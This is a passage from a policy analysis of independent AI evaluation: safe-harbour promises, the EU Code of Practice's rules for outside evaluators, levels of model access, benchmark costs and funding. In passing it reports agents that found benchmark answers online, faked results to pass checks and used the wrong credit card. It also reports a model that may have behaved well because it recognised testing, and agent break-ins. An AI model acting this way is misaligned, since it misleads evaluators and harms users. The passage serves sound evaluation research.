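On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that its customers can adopt. Companies that adopt it recognise good-faith AI research as authorised, agree not to take legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support researchers if a third party brings a claim. These commitments are close to the legal half of the 2024 proposal and cover the safety research that the Justice Department's policy may not. The announcement contains no explicit promise to keep accounts open or hear appeals, so Lena could still lose her account after 60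 messages.

Companies that adopt the framework can display a banner on their HackerOne profile. Neither the announcement nor CyberScoop names an AI developer that has adopted it. HackerOne lists Anthropic as a customer, but customers do not have to adopt the framework. It is therefore unclear whether any leading developer had done so by late 2026. The closest known equivalents are still the terms that OpenAI and Cohere had in 2024, and it is uncertain how much safety research OpenAI's wording covers.

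CyberScoop's January article suggests that developers still prefer to choose their testers. OpenAI recruited outside red-teamers through applications and commissioned their work, in some cases for only five to ten hours a year. It ran a separate programme for research on safety and misuse. Anthropic's disclosure policy allowed only the steps "minimally required" to prove a vulnerability and asked researchers to coordinate the timing of publication. One successful prompt might be enough to prove that Lena's flaw exists, but she needs hundreds to measure how often it occurs, and the policy might not protect her when she runs the rest.

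### Attackers who claim to be researchers

The legal promise in a safe harbour gives attackers little cover, though developers may object that attackers could abuse it. An attacker who sells a working jailbreak has broken the *rules on conduct* and loses the protection, and a court can examine the evidence afterwards. Anyone willing to commit fraud is unlikely to worry much about a lawsuit over terms of service anyway.

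The account promise is riskier because the developer has to decide while the messages are still arriving, and an attacker's messages may look just like a researcher's. Suppose a jailbreak works once in 100 attempts and the developer normally closes an account after 50 flagged requests. An attacker with one account has about a 40% chance of at least one success. If the developer allows 300 attempts to anyone who claims to be a researcher, the chance rises to 95%. The attacker could also make 300 attempts with six ordinary accounts, so falsely claiming to be a researcher saves them from opening five more. This helps the attacker more if the developer is good at keeping banned users out.

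Disclosure duties make posing as a tester less useful to an attacker, because reporting a flaw helps the developer repair it. But an attacker could report a minor flaw and keep a serious one secret, just as a criminal could earn a CVE credit to pass Anthropic's vetting.

With *review after the fact*, the developer can suspend a suspicious account immediately and restore it if the owner turns out to be honest. This suits studies like Lena's, where a wrongly suspended researcher loses some time and an attacker who is missed at first gains little. If an attacker needed only one answer about a weapon, the suspension would come too late.

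*Independent approval* comes before the research. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profit organisations could authorise researchers and give them traceable keys. The institution would be responsible for any misuse. Developers already run similar identity checks for permissive cyber models, but under this proposal somebody other than the developer would decide. This is probably the best way to keep attackers out, but it excludes some honest testers. Southen, an artist, might have no institution to vouch for him, and a university might refuse to accept responsibility for risky work. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the arrangement would be severely limited if developers accepted only a few partners or left out their critics.

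Klyman and colleagues go too far when they say that safety testing "does not entail additional safety risks". They argue that foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway, but a tolerant account policy could still help less capable attackers. The original proposal is more cautious and calls for more evidence on this trade-off. It also says that combining prior and later review may work best. For instance, a developer could accept simple registration for research on bias or medical advice and require independent approval for research on weapons.

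### What a safe harbour does not provide

Even with a safe harbour, Lena would need money for her 400 messages and for a Welsh-speaking doctor to judge the answers. Some developers give researchers free credits, but that decision is separate from offering a safe harbour.

Legal protection would not give Lena deeper access to the model. If the chatbot refuses a request, she cannot tell whether the model declined or a separate filter blocked the answer. The developer may also change the model halfway through her study without telling her, and her first 200 results would then not be comparable with the rest.

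The developer would not have to weaken its safeguards, so if Lena fails to get past them, her result could still be a false negative.

A company's promise also cannot override criminal law. Knowingly generating sexual images of children may be a crime whatever the purpose, and even keeping the evidence may be illegal. Longpre and colleagues therefore ask governments to issue clear guidelines for responsible testing of this kind and to protect it where appropriate. They wrote their proposal for US law, and European protection for evaluators depends on separate rules.

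The promise also binds only the company that makes it. HackerOne limits its framework to systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. If Lena tests a health company's chatbot that runs on another developer's model, the health company can promise not to sue her, but that promise does not stop the model's developer from suing.

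## How much access outside evaluators get: the EU Code of Practice

A safe harbour protects outside testers but does not let them see inside a model or test it before release. In the EU, developers of the most advanced models face some pressure to allow both. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires them to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, which are risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced AI abilities. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) describes one way to comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers that do not sign must meet the same legal duties another way.

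The Code's Safety and Security chapter covers four systemic risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would have models advanced enough to fall under it. A startup that builds a shop chatbot on someone else's model has no duties under this chapter.

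### When a developer needs an outside evaluation

Before releasing a model, the developer must get qualified outsiders to evaluate it for each systemic risk, in addition to running its own tests. The full text, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, allows two exceptions.

The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference is usually a model that has gone through the full risk assessment, or one that was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. The new model must score no higher on quick tests of its abilities, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. The developer must also not foresee any new way for the model to cause harm, or know of any difference that would make it more dangerous. This spares developers a full evaluation after every small update. But the developer makes the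 comparison itself, so if its quick tests miss a new ability, no outsider may look for it.

The second exception applies when the developer searches early but finds no qualified evaluator. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The think tank interface argues for outside assessment by default, with an exemption only after a failed four-week search. That search period is almost the same as the Code's, but the proposal would remove the exception for similarly safe models.

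### Who counts as a qualified evaluator

An evaluator must have expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and suitable information security, and must agree to protect confidential information it receives. The Code lists three signs of expertise, any of which may be enough: a PhD or equivalent experience, a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used, or three years of work in a relevant field. Even a very small group could meet these criteria.

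Independence may be harder for a small evaluator to prove. The evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, but the Code sets no threshold for how much income from one client amounts to dependence. A large firm that earns 5% of its income from a developer is plainly more likely to qualify as independent than a three-person firm that earns 80% from it, even if the small firm is more critical in practice.

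### Free access and protection after release

Once a model is on the market, the developer must also give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version, to the model's written reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Only the access is free, so evaluators may still have to pay their own staff. The developer must publish its criteria for choosing among applicants. Similarly safe models are exempt here too.

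The developer may not train its models on the evaluators' questions or the answers without permission, which helps to keep hidden test sets hidden. It also may not retaliate by legal or technical means, as long as the evaluators:

- do not deliberately disrupt the service
- do not deliberately misuse confidential user data, and delete any they come across
- do not use their access in ways that seriously endanger the public
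- do not use their findings to threaten anyone
- follow the developer's published procedure for disclosing flaws.

That procedure can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. The protection against retaliation resembles the safe harbour proposals, since "technical" retaliation presumably includes closing an account. But it seems to cover only evaluators the developer has admitted, so a doctoral student testing a chatbot through an ordinary account probably cannot rely on it.

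Small developers can ask the European Commission's AI Office for support or resources for both kinds of outside evaluation, and can send it less detailed reports. Few small companies can train a model that falls under the chapter, so small evaluators may need help more than small developers do, but these provisions do not help them.

### Who signed, and what enforcement has changed

In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Some signatories have no model with systemic risk, so they do not have to bring in evaluators. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that Meta had declined to sign and that signatories could expect less scrutiny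 and smaller fines. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which make leading open-weight models, were not on the list either.

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of requests covered independent external evaluations, security and the monitoring of released models. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

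The EU AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic information requests about the break-ins by their agents in the summer, according to a Euronews report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

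A developer that gives outsiders little access may therefore have to explain that decision to a regulator that can fine it. But a request for information is an early step, and these accounts don't mention any order to give evaluators deeper access.

### Three levels of access

Such an order would have to specify how much access is enough. The Code calls for "adequate" access, including a view of the model's internals "as appropriate". Its glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Two developers could read this definition and give evaluators very different levels of access.

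Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access to show the differences. They consider separately what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer reveals about it, and how long the test lasts.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | *Black-box*: answers, written reasoning, versions with weaker safeguards, versions from earlier in training | *Grey-box*: also retraining on the evaluator's own data, the probability of each possible next word, the filters' responses | *White-box*: also the model's full internal calculations, retraining with a goal the evaluator defines, the filters themselves |
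| Information | Sensitive topics in the training data, hidden instructions, details of the safeguards, assurances about internal tests | Also the product's settings and a detailed account of how the developer ran its tests | Also a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports, the thresholds at which filters act |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
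| Suggested use | A minor update or a low-risk model | A significant jump in ability | A release that depends on the result |
| Standard in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |

Charnock and colleagues consider Level 1 the minimum under the Code and think leading developers could offer Level 2 today. They acknowledge that others may interpret the Code differently. For instance, they sometimes treat 20 business days as a requirement, but the Code gives it only as an example of a suitable period.

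Linking the levels to the Code could also lower the minimum access for evaluators, because the glossary defines best practice as what developers of these models accept as best, and they could all agree to give evaluators very little. A regulator could avoid this by asking what access a test needs to detect the danger, which is closer to the words "suitable and necessary".

### One release, three results

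In this hypothetical case, a developer plans to release Kestrel, a model much better at science than its predecessor. It hires a firm of one virologist and two programmers to test whether Kestrel can solve problems in a virology laboratory as well as an expert. The firm has 100 hidden questions and 20 business days, or 60 working days of staff time.

*At Level 1*, the firm tests a version without safeguards. Kestrel answers 14 questions correctly. Its written reasoning often stops early, so it may lack the knowledge or may not be using the knowledge it has. The firm reports that it found no expert-level ability but has low confidence in the result.

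*At Level 2*, the firm can retrain Kestrel on sample questions from unrelated fields, so that it learns to give full answers without learning any virology. Its score on the same 100 questions rises to 46, so the Level 1 result was a false negative. The developer's account of its own tests also shows that its staff gave Kestrel only one attempt at each question, which helps explain why they missed the ability.

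*At Level 3*, the firm can also test whether a fix worked. If the developer tries to remove the dangerous knowledge from Kestrel and the score falls to 10, the firm cannot tell from the answers alone whether the knowledge is gone or just no longer appears in them. White-box access lets an evaluator look for traces of it inside the model. The breakdown of the training data may also show which papers got past the developer's filters.

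But none of the three people specialises in model internals, and they could spend a month just reading the developer's reports. Without more time or a partner, they would probably learn little more at Level 3 than at Level 2.

If the developer allowed only four days, the firm would have 12 working days of staff time. It could run its questions once with existing software. It would have no time to prepare and check a retraining experiment, so it would report the misleading score of 14 even if the developer offered it everything in the table.

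### Evidence that access changes the result

Charnock and colleagues base part of their case on Che and co-authors' (2025) work on *model tampering*, which means changing a model's parameters or internal signals instead of only rewording the prompt. They cite it as evidence that tampering can reveal dangerous abilities that prompt-based tests miss, and that evaluators get more robust results when they can see the model's internal state. They also say black-box tests have proved unreliable at finding *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off.

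The evidence on white-box tests comes from open-weight models. As far as Charnock and colleagues could tell, no outside evaluator had tested a closed model with full white-box access by January 2026. Evaluators would plausibly gain as much from such access to the strongest commercial models, since closed and open models work in broadly similar ways, but this is an inference.

The meaning of a tampering result also depends on whether the model's weights are open. Attackers can tamper with an open-weight model in the same way, so the test shows a present danger. They normally cannot change a closed model's parameters, so a dangerous ability that appears only after tampering shows what could happen if somebody stole the model or found a better jailbreak. A developer could fairly object to treating that result as proof that the product is unsafe now.

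Grey-box access can help evaluators measure the risk of rare dangerous answers. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who collects 500 answers has a 61% chance of never seeing it (0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). If the developer reveals the probability of each next word, the evaluator can calculate how likely the dangerous answer is without waiting for it to appear. This works only for answers the evaluator has thought of, so open-ended testing is still necessary.

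Some documented tests have been short. AISI and Apollo, another evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues argue that tests of up to three weeks usually find only obvious problems, because evaluators have no time to design new methods or repeat failed runs. In Apollo's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely deceived anyone, but Apollo was concerned that the model might have behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested. More time and fuller records could have helped Apollo find out whether this was the reason.

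These cases show that tests were short, but they don't show how many dangers the tests missed. A developer could measure that by giving the same model to two equally skilled teams, one with five days at Level 1 and the other with 20 days at Level 2, and comparing their findings.

### Objections from developers

Deeper access can expose a developer's trade secrets. An evaluator who sees the model's next-word probabilities may be able to work out its size and parts of its design. With white-box access, an evaluator might even reconstruct some of the model's parameters. Evaluators who work for several developers could also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

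In tests before release, the Code bars the developer from storing or analysing the evaluator's questions and the model's answers without permission. This protects the test from the developer, but makes it harder for the developer to notice a dishonest evaluator. Anthropic, by contrast, generally keeps data from members of its Cyber Verification Program to look for misuse.

Staffing is the other main objection. The company's staff have to set up the access, answer questions and supervise the evaluators, and those with the right experience may be busy with the release. A 20-day test may also delay the launch. If the developer keeps improving the model during the test, the evaluators may be testing a version quite different from the one released.

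### Ways to open a model safely

Charnock and colleagues describe several measures that could reduce these risks.

**A controlled interface** keeps the model on the developer's servers. The evaluator sends an instruction, such as a request to retrain the model on certain data, and receives only the result, so it cannot copy the model directly. The results can still reveal trade secrets, because they would include the probabilities that reveal a model's design. The developer could limit the number of requests, but too low a limit would weaken the test.

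**A secure enclave** is a sealed part of a computer in which a program can run without the computer's owner seeing its data. The developer could load the model, the evaluator could load the hidden questions, and only the agreed results would come out. This protects both sides, whereas a confidentiality agreement mainly protects the developer. Enclaves are still inconvenient because all the parties have to be online at the same time. Charnock and colleagues also expect that such tools must become more efficient before evaluators can rely on them for large computations.

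The AEF-1 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, so that developers and evaluators do not have to negotiate every contract from scratch. It recommends giving evaluators the model's hidden instructions, information about its training, earlier test results and known weaknesses where these matter to the test. The Forum also recommends that evaluators be able to retrain a model if its users can. But AEF-1 requires "sufficient technical access", which is about as vague as the Code's "appropriate".

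Limited accounts expire automatically, give access only to the files a person needs, and record what that person does. For very sensitive documents, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that part of the audit team could read them on the developer's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. A liaison at the company could handle practical questions to reduce the burden on other staff.

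Together these measures address concerns about theft better than concerns about delay. Charnock and colleagues add that developers often invite outside evaluators when no law requires it, so the benefits of wider access might outweigh the drawbacks. That argument is weak, because those developers chose how much access to give. Their choice shows that they value tests on their own terms, but it is little evidence that the benefits of deeper access would outweigh the drawbacks for them.

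### Do the conditions favour established evaluators?

The security conditions probably put small evaluators at a disadvantage, even though each is reasonable. A developer has to run background checks on contractors who might gain access to the parameters of an unreleased model. The evaluator needs secure computers and written procedures, and may have to send staff to the developer's offices. Dividing sensitive tasks among different people is also much harder for a team of three than for a team of 30.

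Suppose these preparations take 15 working days of staff time per test. They would use a quarter of the three-person firm's 60 days, but only 2.5% of the 600 days available to a team of 30. In a four-day test, the small firm would spend more staff time on the preparations than on testing the model.

Developers also have reason to choose evaluators they already know. A developer that has already checked a government institute's security has little incentive to repeat the process for a startup. OpenAI and Anthropic have given AISI and its US counterpart several versions of their filters, details of how they work and lists of known weaknesses. This shows that access well beyond ordinary prompting is workable, but it went to government institutes.

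The Code does contain some openings for newcomers. It accepts equivalent experience instead of a degree, and applicants should be able to see from the published selection criteria what they lack. Whether these openings help will depend on the criteria developers write. A rule that applicants must have tested three leading models, for example, would exclude even skilled evaluators who had never received access.

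Accreditation could reduce the repeated costs. An outside body would check an evaluator's skill, independence and security once, and every developer could accept the result. interface thinks the AI Office should oversee such a scheme, and Brundage and colleagues propose certificates with different tiers and specialities. A small firm might then qualify for biology tests at Level 2 without meeting the security requirements for Level 3. An expensive certificate, though, would give large firms another advantage. Brundage and colleagues also suggest consortia and subcontracting, which would let the virologist's firm supply the biology expertise while a larger partner provided security and knowledge of model internals.

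The better way to help small evaluators would be to share the cost of meeting security requirements, for example through public test facilities. Weakening the requirements would be a mistake, because a careless three-person firm can leak as much as a large one.

### How much still depends on the developer

Even a well-resourced and trusted evaluator can lose access. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without letting AISI test it first, although it had let US bodies do so. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the US access to the model.

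Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna followed on 22 September. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. Neither company confirmed this to ITPro. If the report is right, the request may have been for a delay rather than a permanent ban, but a delay until launch still prevents AISI from warning anyone beforehand. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so the exclusion was not complete.

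If Politico's sources are correct, AISI's access depended on nationality, much as the US government's approval of customers affected who could use OpenAI's models. No one has suggested that AISI lacked the skill or security for these tests. The Code would not necessarily have helped, because it requires qualified independent evaluators but does not entitle any particular body to take part, so a developer could comply by using only American evaluators.

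Developers have also offered more access voluntarily. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedding outside evaluators in AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment. OpenAI had already let outside researchers work briefly on its premises after the Hugging Face break-in.

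An embedded evaluator could start work while the model was still in training, which could solve the problem of short tests. The evaluator could also see how the company makes decisions, which is impossible through an interface alone. But an evaluator who works beside a developer's staff for months may become reluctant to criticise them, and needs the company's goodwill to stay. Brundage and colleagues recommend protections for auditors in general that would suit this role, including disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before anyone moves between auditing and the industry.

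The public also needs to know what embedded evaluators can see and whether they can publish without the company's consent. For models covered by the Code, signatories must tell the AI Office what access and resources each outside evaluator received, or have the evaluator report this directly. They must also supply the evaluators' available reports, subject to confidentiality. The AI Office could use these records to publish how many days each evaluator had and which of the three access levels was closest to what it received, without revealing trade secrets.

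## What a strict test costs, who pays and who is exempt

An evaluator with full access to a model still has to pay to run it. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports the expense for HAL, a Princeton University project that compares AI agents. Its 21,730 runs covered nine models and nine benchmarks and cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each. In each run, an agent attempted one task. The total was high because each benchmark contains dozens or hundreds of tasks, and an agent has to attempt all of them again whenever the testers change the model or its *scaffold*, the software that gives the model tools and memory.

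### What the $40,000 revealed

In the large sample from Kapoor and colleagues, spending more on a model often did not improve accuracy. High reasoning effort was no more accurate than low effort in 21 of 36 comparisons. The scaffold also mattered a great deal. On a benchmark of web tasks, one combination of model and scaffold cost $171 and another cost $1,577, yet their accuracy differed by only two percentage points.

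Kapoor and colleagues found problems in the saved logs that the scores did not show. In eight cases an agent found the benchmark's answers online. Other agents wrote made-up results into their code to pass the automatic checks, and some used the wrong credit card to book a flight. The researchers also found that one scaffold contained examples from the benchmark it was being tested on, so they had to discard runs they had already paid for.

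HAL mostly ran each combination once, so its results reveal little about how consistently an agent performs. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the company's community blog, estimates that running each combination eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. It cites a customer-service benchmark on which an agent's score can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% if it has to succeed eight times in a row. The 25% figure matters to a shop that wants a reliable chatbot. For a hacking agent, the more relevant measure is how often at least one of the eight attempts succeeds, because an attacker can ignore the failures.

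### The price of longer tests

Tests cost more when their tasks more closely resemble real work. The table gives the cost of testing one agent once. The first four rows come from the Hugging Face article, and the last comes from *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Repairs 50 faults in real software | $4–$1,600 |
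| GAIA | Answers questions that need web searches and reasoning | $8–$2,829 |
| MLE-bench | Enters 75 machine-learning contests | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Reproduces the results of 20 research papers | About $9,500 |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Tries to solve 68 open mathematics problems | About $20,000 |

Cyber tests can be cheaper. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports an average cost of about $10 per attempt and a maximum below $60, even with a generous limit on how long the agent could work. Some of Irregular's hardest tasks cost nearly $100 per attempt. At AISI's average, running 70 tasks with five attempts at each would cost about $3,500 per model, which many university groups could afford. But these figures cover only the use of the model. Somebody also has to write the tasks, secure the test range and read the logs, and Kapoor and colleagues found that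 setting up a single benchmark could take one person a week.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined benchmark results with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 per year. But the cost of running whichever model held the record rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, because the best models were larger and reasoned at greater length.

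Suppose testing today's best model costs $10,000. At those rates, testing an equally capable model a year from now would cost $1,000 to $2,000, but testing the new best model would cost $30,000 to $180,000. A university group with a fixed budget could therefore test last year's abilities thoroughly or this year's superficially. Waiting is also risky. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones on cyber tasks by only four to seven months, so attackers may have the ability before the group can afford to measure it.

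The upper figure is uncertain because only five to seven models set a record on each of the three benchmarks. The data for software engineering are also too sparse to establish that prices fell at all. Gundlach and colleagues left out the newer agent benchmarks, which they say are becoming prohibitively expensive, so their estimates may understate the problem for anyone testing agents.

### What a smaller sample loses

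The obvious way to save money is to run fewer tasks. The full SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, and HAL used the version with 50. If a model succeeds at a proportion *p* of tasks and the test contains *n* of them, the *standard error*, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

At a success rate of 50%, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points with 500 tasks and 7.1 with 50, so the 95% margin of error grows from about 4 points either way to about 14. A tester who cuts the bill by 90% by running 50 tasks instead of 500 gets a result about a third as precise, which may be a worthwhile trade for a rough check.

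A small test is poorly suited to comparing two similar models. If each model attempts a separate set of 50 tasks, their scores must differ by about 20 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. With 500 tasks each, about 6 points would be enough. Giving both models the same tasks usually reduces the difference needed, but many published comparisons are still weaker than they look. *evalci* (2026), a paper that introduces software for analysing test results, re-examined one public leaderboard and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

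Repeating the same tasks does not fully solve the problem. Fifty tasks attempted ten times each produce 500 results, but a model that fails a task once will probably fail it again. If it always gave the same result on a given task, the standard error would still be 7.1 points. According to *evalci*, the true error can be more than three times the usual estimate when testers ignore the link between repeated results. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends calculating in advance whether a test has enough questions to detect the difference that matters. This calculation is free and could save a small tester from paying for a result too imprecise to use.

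Small samples often miss rare successes, just as a few hundred clean probes of a chatbot can miss rare failures. If a model can complete 1% of a large pool of dangerous tasks, a random sample of 50 will usually include none of the tasks it can complete, so the test will miss the capability.

### What stopping early loses

A tester can also save money by stopping each attempt sooner. Testers usually limit an attempt by its number of *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI found that about 8% of its cyber tasks were solved only after it raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain cost more than the last.

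AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows how much the token limit can change a test's conclusion. AISI estimated the length of the longest tasks that the best models could complete at least 80% of the time. Measured by the time a skilled person would need, the estimate was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per attempt and about 14 hours with 50 million. Attempts at long tasks run out of tokens first, so a low limit hides the abilities that would worry an evaluator most. Newer models also gain more than older ones from a higher limit, so a limit that was adequate last year may now be too low.

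In a similar example, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems in Epoch AI's mathematics test with a limit of $300 per problem. Epoch AI then made further attempts with larger budgets and different setups, and Astra solved three more. Every solution to those three cost more than $300, so the original limit would have cut them all off. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

More computing does not always improve results. AISI found that models stopped improving within the usual limits on a benchmark of health questions, probably because they could not check their answers as they can check whether a program runs. A tester can look for the point where improvement stops by plotting the success rate against the amount spent. If the curve is still rising at the spending limit, the score is only a lower bound, and the report should give the limit alongside the score.

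### Choosing the most informative tasks

A tester can lose less information by choosing tasks carefully instead of at random. A task that all agents pass or all agents fail does not help rank them. Under *item response theory*, a set of methods from educational testing, the information from a task is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that an agent passes it. This is 0.25 for a task with a 50% pass rate and about 0.05 for one with a 95% pass rate, so the first gives about five times as much information.

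Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, turned this into a simple rule of keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents passed. Across seven benchmarks, the rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and preserved the ranking of agents well. On the six benchmarks with price data, it would save about $450 of the roughly $800 it costs to run a typical agent on HAL's benchmarks.

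Computing can be cut much further when a model only has to answer questions. The Hugging Face article cites studies that cut it by a factor of 100 to 200 for such benchmarks with little change in the rankings, compared with 2 to 3.5 for agent benchmarks. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) describe the general method in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*. The tester collects the answers of earlier models, picks a small set of informative questions that do not duplicate one another, and fits a formula that predicts the full score from the answers to those questions. With results from 30 earlier models, 5% of the questions were enough for fairly accurate predictions, but their method did poorly with results from very few models.

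Safety tests can be shortened even further in some cases. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. For several of the benchmarks, about ten questions were enough to estimate the full score if a program used each answer to choose the next question. This reduced the cost by 97% to 99%. The same methods could detect when a developer had changed a model without telling its users, which would help a researcher whose study lasts for months.

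These savings depend on the new model behaving like the earlier ones. On their own, ten safe answers show only that the failure rate is below about 26%, with 95% confidence. The rest of the precision comes from the pattern in the other 192 models. A model that has learned an unusual dangerous behaviour may not fit that pattern. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) adds that safety benchmarks cover very different harms, so a good result on one may not be evidence about another.

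Ndzomga's rule has a more serious weakness for dangerous-capability evaluations, because it drops the hardest tasks. If no earlier agent could do 20 of a test's 100 hacking tasks, the rule removes those 20. A new model that can do eight of them will rank near the top on the shortened test, but the test will not reveal that the model can do tasks no earlier agent could. Ndzomga advises against the rule when a tester needs to make absolute claims about ability, and recommends a full run after a large jump in performance.

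The rule also requires results from earlier runs. Five to ten agents have to complete the full benchmark before a tester knows which tasks are of medium difficulty, and a stable selection takes about 15. Even then, too few tasks may qualify. On one scientific programming benchmark, only four of the 65 tasks did. A small evaluator with a new, hidden test has no earlier results and would have to pay for those runs itself.

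If testers published results for each task instead of only a total, others could reuse them. The Hugging Face article argues that developers, academics, auditors and journalists often pay separately for overlapping tests, and that a shared format would save more money than all the methods for shortening tests. Sharing detailed results works well for tests of ordinary software repair. But the logs of a successful hacking agent may contain a usable attack, so their owner might have to publish only whether each attempt succeeded.

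### Public schemes

Governments can pay for some of this, or match companies that need tests with firms that sell them. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox matches them. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit backed by the government, opened it in July 2025 after a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The organisations brought applications such as chatbots and document summarisers, and the testers worked out how to check them.

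Participants in the pilot found that general benchmarks missed many risks specific to an application, and that suitable test data was rarely available at the start. They recommended checking an application's intermediate steps as well as its final answers, and having people check any scoring done by AI models. Testers with small budgets therefore still need skilled people to decide what to test and prepare the data, even if computing becomes cheaper.

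A startup that sells testing may benefit most from such a scheme by gaining a client with a real system. That experience could later help it meet conditions like Anthropic's requirement for a recent contract or test report. Because the sandbox focuses on applications, it suits a startup with a product better than a researcher who wants to measure the dangerous abilities of an underlying model.

Other governments have chosen different kinds of support:

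- **The UK** announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund in September 2025 to support new methods of testing. That is worth roughly 45 repetitions of HAL with eight attempts per task, so it could pay for better tools but not for routine testing across the industry.
- **The EU's** AI Act requires every member state to have a *regulatory sandbox*, in which a company can develop and test a system under a regulator's supervision. Access is generally free for small companies. The Act originally set August 2026 as the deadline. The EU also helps to fund testing facilities for health care, farming, manufacturing and cities, where companies can try AI products in realistic conditions.
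- **The US** started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024, which gives researchers computing time, data and access to models. It is mainly for academics and educators, so a commercial testing firm would usually have to look elsewhere.

Like Singapore's, the European schemes help companies test products. The American scheme comes closest to what an academic needs to test a model, but it relies partly on contributions from companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. An academic with a public grant could therefore be using credits from the developer whose model they are testing.

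### Credits from the companies under test

AI developers have offered much larger sums than these public funds, mostly as credits for their own models. The table shows what three schemes cover, according to OpenAI's April announcement, OpenAI's *Daybreak* and Anthropic's August announcement.

| Scheme | Value | Intended recipients |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program | $10 million in credits | Teams with a record of finding and repairing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure |
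| OpenAI's Daybreak subsidy | $1 billion in subsidised access over six months | State and local governments, operators of critical infrastructure, community banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers |
| Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund | $35 million in credits | Organisations that help open-source maintainers secure their software |

None of the three lists testing AI models among its purposes. A startup might qualify for OpenAI's grants if it secures open-source software, like the security companies Socket and Semgrep, which were among the first recipients. But OpenAI asks for a proven record, which a new firm may not have. A university group could plausibly apply to Anthropic's fund with a method for automatically repairing open-source software, since one of the fund's three areas is automation that other projects can copy. However, Anthropic is starting with a few large grants,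 which probably favours established organisations.

OpenAI's largest scheme supports finding and fixing security vulnerabilities, so a group that studies dangerous advice from chatbots would probably not qualify just by being a non-profit. Academics can sometimes get credits through a separate arrangement, as Kapoor and colleagues did when OpenAI paid for tests of its own models on HAL.

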